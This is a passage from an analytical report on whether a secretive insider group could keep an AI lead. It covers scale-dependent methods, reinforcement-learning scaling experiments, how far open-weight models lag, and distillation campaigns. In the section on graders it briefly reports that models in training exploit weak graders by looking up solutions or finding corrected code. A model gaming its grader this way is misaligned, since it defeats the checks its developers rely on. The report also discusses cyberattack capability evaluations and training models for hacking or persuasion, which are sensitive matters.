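| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
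| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

As the team expected, the compute-dependent methods did badly in the smaller model and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. But the gains from the compute-independent methods also changed with model size. The combined gain in the last row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods may favour small labs. The team tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend in either direction, and stopped training long before the models had finished learning.

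A further problem with the multi-query attention result is that Sanderson and colleagues measured only training efficiency. The technique's main benefit is that it reduces the memory a model needs while it writes text. In the original experiments, it made that stage about 12 times faster and hardly changed the speed of training. In the revised paper, Sanderson and colleagues defend the classification by pointing out that training efficiency still improved with model size. But the rise from 0.67 to 0.93 only shows that the method did less harm in a bigger model, not that anyone needs a large cluster to benefit from it.

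### Discovery can be cheap

If a method helps only at scale, researchers without much compute might never notice it. That would protect an insider group from independent rediscovery as well as from leaks. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) is a summary of the Chicago team's work by one of its members. Josephson argues that large clusters give labs a research advantage because the most valuable methods may look useless or even harmful in small experiments.

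Past innovations suggest that this protection is limited. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used in their published experiments. The transformer experiments used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nine innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, although testing one of them required hardware equivalent to nearly 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

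About half of the 36 pretraining methods would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The catalogue understates how much compute discovery takes, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed each method in larger models. It also covers only openly described models, so it excludes methods that closed labs have kept secret. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. The Chinchilla study took about 10²³ operations, thousands of times as many as the transformer. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, still well below what a frontier training run used in 2025.

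A researcher may need little compute to develop the first version of an idea but a lot to prove that it works in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have.

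If Josephson is right, a leak would be particularly useful to a large rival. Outsiders can come up with many of the same ideas, but a lab that has tested them at full scale knows which ones work.

### Who benefits from a leak

Suppose an insider group's secret method leaked, and its savings grew with compute along the same curve as the Chinchilla rule's. A small rival could save less than a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations, while a large rival could save 94% in a run of 10²⁴. The large rival matters more to the group because it has a realistic chance of building a comparable model. Scale-dependence would protect the group from universities and small companies, but would do little to protect it from another frontier lab unless the group had considerably more compute than that lab.

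If a secret method helps equally at every scale, leaking it gives everyone the same proportional gain. A threefold improvement for a frontier lab is also threefold for a start-up, so after the leak they differ only in how much compute they have.

Large rivals may also discover a scale-dependent method without a leak. Forethought points out that as compute grows, the gain becomes large enough that even a clumsy experiment reveals it. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, but researchers would still notice. Such a secret would therefore be harder to keep as competitors bought more chips.

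Released models provide some evidence that secrets matter less at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) statistically analyzed 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found that differences in training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among frontier models. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Leading labs probably had similar methods by the time they released their models, and differed mainly in how much compute they used. But the analysis would miss an insider group's best technique if it had been used only in an unreleased model. It might also attribute to compute part of the gain from a method that works better at larger scale, since that gain grows with compute.

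How long a compute lead lasts once methods are public also depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a lab that spends exponentially more on training over time with one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from the same new algorithms and cheaper hardware. On any test with a maximum score, the gap eventually disappears because the lab that spends less also gets close to its own limit on that test. On a measure with no maximum, the gap can last forever if performance keeps rising fast enough with compute.

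Both kinds of measure can apply to the same skill. A programmer who wants a model to complete one-hour tasks reliably would eventually see little difference between the two labs' models, while one who wants it to complete the longest task possible would keep preferring the richer lab's model. The mathematical result concerns the very long run, so even a gap that eventually closes could last for years.

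An insider group might want AI both for fixed tasks and for contests against other AIs. A rival with less compute could eventually do a fixed task, such as finding a known type of flaw in old software, about as well as the group. Breaking into a network that another AI is defending is more like a game, because each side has to outperform the other. Fogelson and colleagues count performance in games among the measures on which a compute lead persists, so the group might keep its advantage in such a contest as long as it kept increasing its compute faster than its rivals, even if they knew all its methods.

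## Reinforcement learning at a scale few can afford

DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning training, much less than it spent on pretraining V3. If reinforcement learning now costs about as much as pretraining, a leaked post-training recipe is mainly useful to rivals with a lot of chips.

### How much the training has grown

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely to scaling up pretraining about a millionfold, and describes a later shift towards reinforcement learning. The first large increases in reinforcement-learning compute came quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's announcement of o3 for a more than tenfold increase from o1 to its successor, o3, and cites xAI for a similar increase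 from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

These company statements give ratios, not amounts. R1-Zero gives a rough idea of what the ratios could mean, since its reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as V3's pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and a second would make reinforcement learning take almost four times as much compute as pretraining. A lab can make such an increase only once or twice before reinforcement learning uses most of its compute and can grow no faster than the total.

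The most specific public figure for 2026 appears to come from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base. This is weak evidence for Digital Applied's conclusion that frontier labs in general now spend more on post-training than on pretraining, because a company can reach such a ratio if its base model took little compute to pretrain.

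Outside analysts agree that labs are scaling up reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis judged that labs were still spending little on it compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, thought that increases in reinforcement-learning compute were producing major gains in capability.

The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or chip-hours. In reinforcement learning, much of the chips' time goes to generating answers, which uses their arithmetic capacity poorly. Epoch AI assumes that labs get 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed in this stage and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning involves half as many operations as a chip-hour of pretraining. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3,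 so a rival copying o3 now should need less compute than OpenAI did.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to predict the result of a long training run from a short one. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

The team mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and set aside 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times and the team recorded the share of correct attempts. The team first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see which still mattered. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours.

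In stable runs, scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after compute C, and R0 is the starting score. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R0 is 0.30, A is 0.70, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. After 2,500 hours, Cmid/C is 4, so the model has made one-fifth of the possible 0.40 gain and scores 0.38. It scores 0.50 after 10,000 hours and 0.62 after 40,000. The first 10,000 hours add 0.20, and the next 30,000 add only 0.12.

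The curve predicted the longest run well. When the team fitted it to data from the first 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the model's score levelled off near 0.65. At an illustrative $5 an hour, this run would cost $500,000 and all the experiments about $2 million. Both are far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei expected labs to spend on reinforcement learning, so the curve might not hold at the frontier.

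It is also less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held up for mathematics and for average scores, but were less reliable for coding and planning. One of the runs showed little sign of levelling off, so its ceiling is hard to estimate.

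### What raised the ceiling

In the early comparisons, a few software changes raised the ceiling, A, considerably. The largest measured gain came from more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into changes to the model, also did much better than DAPO, a popular variant of DeepSeek's GRPO. A also rose when the team ignored problems on which every attempt got the same score, and when it retired problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

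Other choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. PipelineRL, the clearest example, sends updated parameters to the chips generating answers without waiting for them to finish a batch. This reduced idle time but hardly changed the best performance the model could reach. Three ways of scaling the advantages that GRPO calculates performed about equally well.

Most of the choices had less effect on the ceiling, A, once the team had assembled the full recipe. Undoing a single choice usually left A unchanged within the 0.02 margin of error, but made training less efficient. For instance, going back to the DAPO loss lowered the steepness, B, from 2.01 to 1.77. The precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model by then, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Several of these changes seem to fix overlapping problems, so a rival that missed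 one might not lose much.

The changes that more reliably raised the performance ceiling required more compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and so did larger batches. A larger base model helped most. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. A rival could make all of these changes without secret knowledge, but would need enough chips.

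### A faster climb or a higher ceiling

An insider group's secret could lower Cmid or raise A, and each would protect the group's advantage differently. Suppose a secret cuts Cmid in the earlier example from 10,000 GPU-hours to 2,500. The group's model then scores 0.62 after 10,000 GPU-hours, while a rival using the old method needs 40,000 to match it. This ratio is the same at every score, so the secret is a compute-equivalent gain of four, which a rival with enough chips can offset. The gap in scores on this test also shrinks as both sides train for longer. At 160,000 GPU-hours each, the group's model scores 0.69 and the rival's scores 0.68.

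Now suppose that the secret instead raises A from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves Cmid alone.

| GPU-hours the group uses | Group's score | GPU-hours a rival needs with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 16,700 |
| 20,000 | 0.63 | 50,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | No amount is enough |

A rival without this secret could match a small run by using a third more compute, but it could not match a large run with any number of chips, at least while it keeps the same base model and training data. As with some pretraining methods, small experiments would also give outsiders little reason to pursue the idea. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better at low compute end up worse at high compute.

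Disclosure would end either kind of secret in much the same way, because the rival could adopt the method and would then need only the compute. With 2,500 hours of compute, the rival would score 0.40, compared with the group's 0.70 at 40,000 hours. A rival that also had 40,000 hours would match the group's score after one training run. It would also avoid the search for the method, which for ScaleRL took several times as much compute as the longest run.

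### Does reinforcement learning depend on scale?

If reinforcement learning works better on models with more pretraining, a group with a large cluster starts from a better model and also gains more from each hour of reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained a range of them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

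As the compute budget grew, the best-performing split gave a larger share to reinforcement learning, rising from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weak model, was a poor use of compute. Shen and colleagues saw the same relationship between pretraining and later gains in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics. However, these models are very small by current standards, and chess has far fewer possible moves than language has sentences.

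DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training a model of more realistic size, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Reinforcement learning brought one copy to 47% on the AIME. Another copy, trained to imitate solutions written by R1 with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 72.6%. The smaller model could evidently carry out much of R1's reasoning, but it had not found that reasoning by trial and error. DeepSeek concluded that small models might need enormous compute to reach that level by reinforcement learning alone, and might still fall short.

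This comparison is evidence that the results depend on scale, but it does not show that 32 billion parameters are too few. DeepSeek might have used a training recipe whose performance levels off early, and ScaleRL shows how much small technical choices can matter. In March 2025, Alibaba reported that QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, roughly matched R1 on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not explain in detail what examples the model had learned from before the reinforcement learning, so some of its skill may have come from imitation.

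A rival might also replace some of the training by running the model more times. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a mathematics problem at the first attempt, while the base model without that training solved more of the problems when it had 1,024 attempts at each. If a computer can check the answers, a rival with plenty of chips could generate many attempts and keep one that works. This would not always be enough. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Epoch AI likewise thinks that extra attempts are often cheaper for tasks a model can already sometimes do, but that reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible.

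Forethought considers it "rather likely" that reinforcement learning and other important post-training methods depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. The effect of scale is hard to measure because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages, each of which also affects the result. Reinforcement learning may also help most with unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. Forethought's judgment seems right, because the experiments are good evidence that a better base model gains more from reinforcement learning, but none of them involved a frontier model.

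### Environments, graders and data

Published post-training recipes still spread quickly. In January 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi described a method for training several specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and then training one general model to match the relevant specialist on each task. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DeepSeek used the method for V4 in April and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, each with ten or more specialists.

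A group that knows the recipe must still be able to carry it out. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the reasoning model Olmo 3 at the non-profit institute AI2, says that even the model's fairly simple post-training pushed the limits of what the institute could coordinate.

A lab also needs environments, the settings in which a model acts during training, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Each task gives the model a goal, and a grader scores the result. A collection of environments is mostly software and data, so a thief with the files could copy it almost for free, unlike a stock of chips. But an engineer could not memorize it like a short recipe, so a rival that knew only how it worked would have to buy or build its own.

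Many of the tasks and environments used in reinforcement learning are for sale. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost between $20 million and $200 million. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training. For 100,000 tasks, that would be $240 million, more than the tasks themselves would cost.

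Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture-capital firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was a budget under discussion and the second covered only some kinds of environment. Even $1 billion would be only about 5% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026.

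Suppliers of training tasks often serve several rival labs. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which provides training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. A lab can pay for exclusive use, but two founders told Barber and Denain that this costs four to five times as much. Without an exclusive deal, a competitor may be able to buy the same tasks.

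Good graders are harder to buy quickly. A model in training will exploit a weak grader, for instance by looking up the solution or finding the corrected code in a repository's later history. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that preventing this takes many rounds of testing, and that their main bottleneck is keeping quality high while producing more tasks. Even a rival with enough money might therefore need considerable time to get good graders.

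Microsoft has shown that a rich newcomer can do reinforcement learning at large scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained without imitating other companies' models. Its team collected more than 5 million science and mathematics problems and 160,000 programming problems, extracting some from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competition archives and buying others. DeepSeek used about 80,000 problems in total for R1's reasoning training.

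The team also had to check the official answers. Models of four ability levels attempted each problem. When the strongest model usually failed, an AI judge compared its most common answer with the official one, without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the team discarded the problem. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, and Microsoft AI considers it competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many tests. But Microsoft also had about 8,000 GB200 chips for pretraining, which most newcomers lack.

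Some environments are not for sale. Labs increasingly build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and companies such as Cursor can turn their users' work into tasks. An insider group training a model to hack could grade it fairly easily, since a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. Political persuasion would be much harder to grade, because the score would have to reflect whether real people had changed their minds. Ordering such environments from a supplier would reveal what the group was training for, and building them inside the lab would probably require letting more colleagues know.

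## How far behind open-weight models are, and what distillation contributes

Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best closed models indicates how long frontier labs keep an advantage over everyone else. Most estimates of this lag from 2026 fall between two and seven months.

### How researchers measure the lag

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, maintains to compare models over time. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. Amazon's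 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

An open-weight model's lag keeps growing after release until another open-weight model beats it. None had beaten K3.1 Pro by December 3, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. The figure also measures only past progress. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on that date and K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

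Ergo's result suggests that money and chips do not guarantee that a company will catch up quickly. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet Ergo was about three months further behind than Moonshot's model. However, Amazon may have devoted little of its computing power to Ergo.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cybersecurity alone in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier.

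The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web hacking and cryptography. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out such a long plan.

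| Measurement | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leaders | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
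| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Network attacks | Almost 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The size of the gap depends largely on the skill being measured. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure but did badly at hacking. In a joint British and American government test, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

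Open-weight models can also lag in hacking because their developers choose to limit that skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that it still matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. A company that deliberately weakens its model may know how to build a stronger one, so the cyber figures probably overstate the gap in know-how.

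The measured lag also depends on the date the count ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Epoch AI's cyber result compares today's best open-weight model with the closed models of six to seven months ago. If the count ran to October, about two of those months came after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The lag at the announcement would then have been four to five months, in line with AISI's estimate.

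Benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Tests that fewer developers train for tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A commenter on the forum post *How far behind are open models* put an earlier Kimi model ten months behind on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2.

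An average can also hide how the lag changes when a new kind of model appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests each period's models on benchmarks from that period. In each period, one lab jumped ahead with a new approach and others worked out how to copy it. The time open-weight models took to catch up with a period's first closed model halved from each period to the next. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's general lag did not shrink between its two measurements. But the pattern is relevant to an insider group because its best secret might be the approach that starts a new period, when the gap is widest.

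An open-weight model that is months behind may still be good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per version of the browser. If an insider group's plan depended on such attacks, exclusive access to a model six months ahead would give it much less of an advantage once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

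### How distillation works

Distillation may be one reason the lags are short. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer collects questions that exercise a skill, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then filters out the bad ones, for instance by running any code the teacher wrote to check that it works. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, as a model does with ordinary text in pretraining.

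In strict distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. A rival that buys access to the teacher usually sees only the words it produced, so the student learns less from each answer. However, the rival can also have the teacher do other work, such as writing new tasks or grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

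DeepSeek trained several models on R1's answers and published them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | AIME, contest mathematics | MATH, easier mathematics | GPQA, advanced science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
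| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on easier mathematics but was far behind on contest problems and advanced science. A developer can therefore get one narrow skill cheaply with a small student, but needs a large one for broad ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than in general use.

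Training on the answers takes little compute. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter student would need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. The developer still needs a good base model and chips to run the finished student. A lab that wants its model to work reliably in many settings will probably also need large-scale reinforcement learning, since a model learns some things only from its own mistakes.

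Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs to get close to the frontier severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. For example, AI2's Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

### The campaigns Anthropic alleged

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

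According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted help with coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

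In June, Anthropic made a similar allegation about operators it linked to Alibaba. The operators generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, an American technology-policy organisation.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also uses the episode to argue for strict controls on chip exports, which is a reason for some caution about its account. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies had responded by publication.

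Even if the request counts are accurate, they don't measure how much the resulting models improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of training R1. MiniMax's campaign could have made a bigger difference, since Epoch AI thinks it may have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1.

Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. But training on the answers would not need many chips. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on even 100 billion tokens would take only about 2 × 10²² operations, a two-hundredth of R1's total training compute. Anthropic's argument is stronger for pretraining a good student and for running reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader, which both take many chips.

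Chinese documents, which provide evidence independent of Anthropic, describe distillation as a mainstream industrial practice in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported the findings in November. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. They published the work in November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1.

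In a 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. The documents also show that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. Many of these projects trained smaller, specialised models, so they are better evidence that distillation is common than that it explains the performance of China's best models.

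### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the frontier labs' compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be about 14 months behind. The measured general lag of four months corresponds to only a twofold difference in effective compute, so these developers seem to make up a factor of about five in some other way, or about three if the lag is seven months.

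Distillation could explain much of that if Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is right. But the calculation cannot separate distillation from other causes, and it may overstate how much there is to explain, because the labs' training runs differ less in size than their total budgets do.

Some of the difference probably comes from Chinese labs' own research and engineering. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, less than eight weeks after it released GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did", with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Moonshot similarly credited much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

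Lambert concludes that distillation is not the major factor, because a lab can't distil environments, the software to run them or the methods for combining them. He adds that American data companies now sell to Chinese labs, which may be buying some of the same environments as their American rivals. His argument is persuasive about what Z.ai did between June and August, but less so about how Z.ai reached that point, because Claude or GPT answers could have gone into the earlier model or into the examples used to start reinforcement learning.

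Labs that are behind can also copy ideas from published work or hire people who know them. Epoch AI doubts that this helps them much more than it helps frontier labs, which also read their rivals' papers and recruit their researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

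Smuggled or rented chips would reduce Chinese labs' shortage of computing power. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese labs have more chips than the public figures suggest, they have a smaller gap to make up, and some of the progress that people attribute to distillation was due to compute.

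Distillation probably helped several Chinese labs, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason they caught up. SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, acknowledges that benchmark scores alone cannot separate its effect from the effect of Chinese engineering.

### A model that rivals cannot query

A rival can distil a model only if it can get the model's answers. Researchers in Shanghai could use o1's answers within two months because OpenAI sold access to the model, but an insider group could keep its model private. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, since frontier labs could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers.

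If distillation cuts the compute a rival needs by a factor of two to three, and effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, losing access to distillation would set that rival back by 4 to 6.5 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the rival could still query older models from the same lab and the latest ones from its competitors. It could also continue its own research, hire staff, and buy environments and chips. Secrecy would therefore protect the group best if its model were far ahead of every commercially available model.

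Keeping the model private has another effect, which none of the published lags include. They start on the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but the lab's own staff have it earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores sooner with private models. A better estimate of an insider's lead is

lead = time the leader held its model privately + public lag − time the rival held its model privately

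Chinese labs often release a model soon after finishing it. Lambert thinks Z.ai takes days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is the biggest reason Chinese labs appear to keep up.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the private period can matter. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). A commenter on the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* wrote that Anthropic already had it internally in February, which would be 38 to 65 days before the announcement.

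Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat the two models as similarly capable of building complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic's lead was a little over four months counting from the April announcement. Including the time Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, the lead was 167 to 194 days, or about six months, minus the few days Z.ai may have had GLM-5.3 before announcing it.

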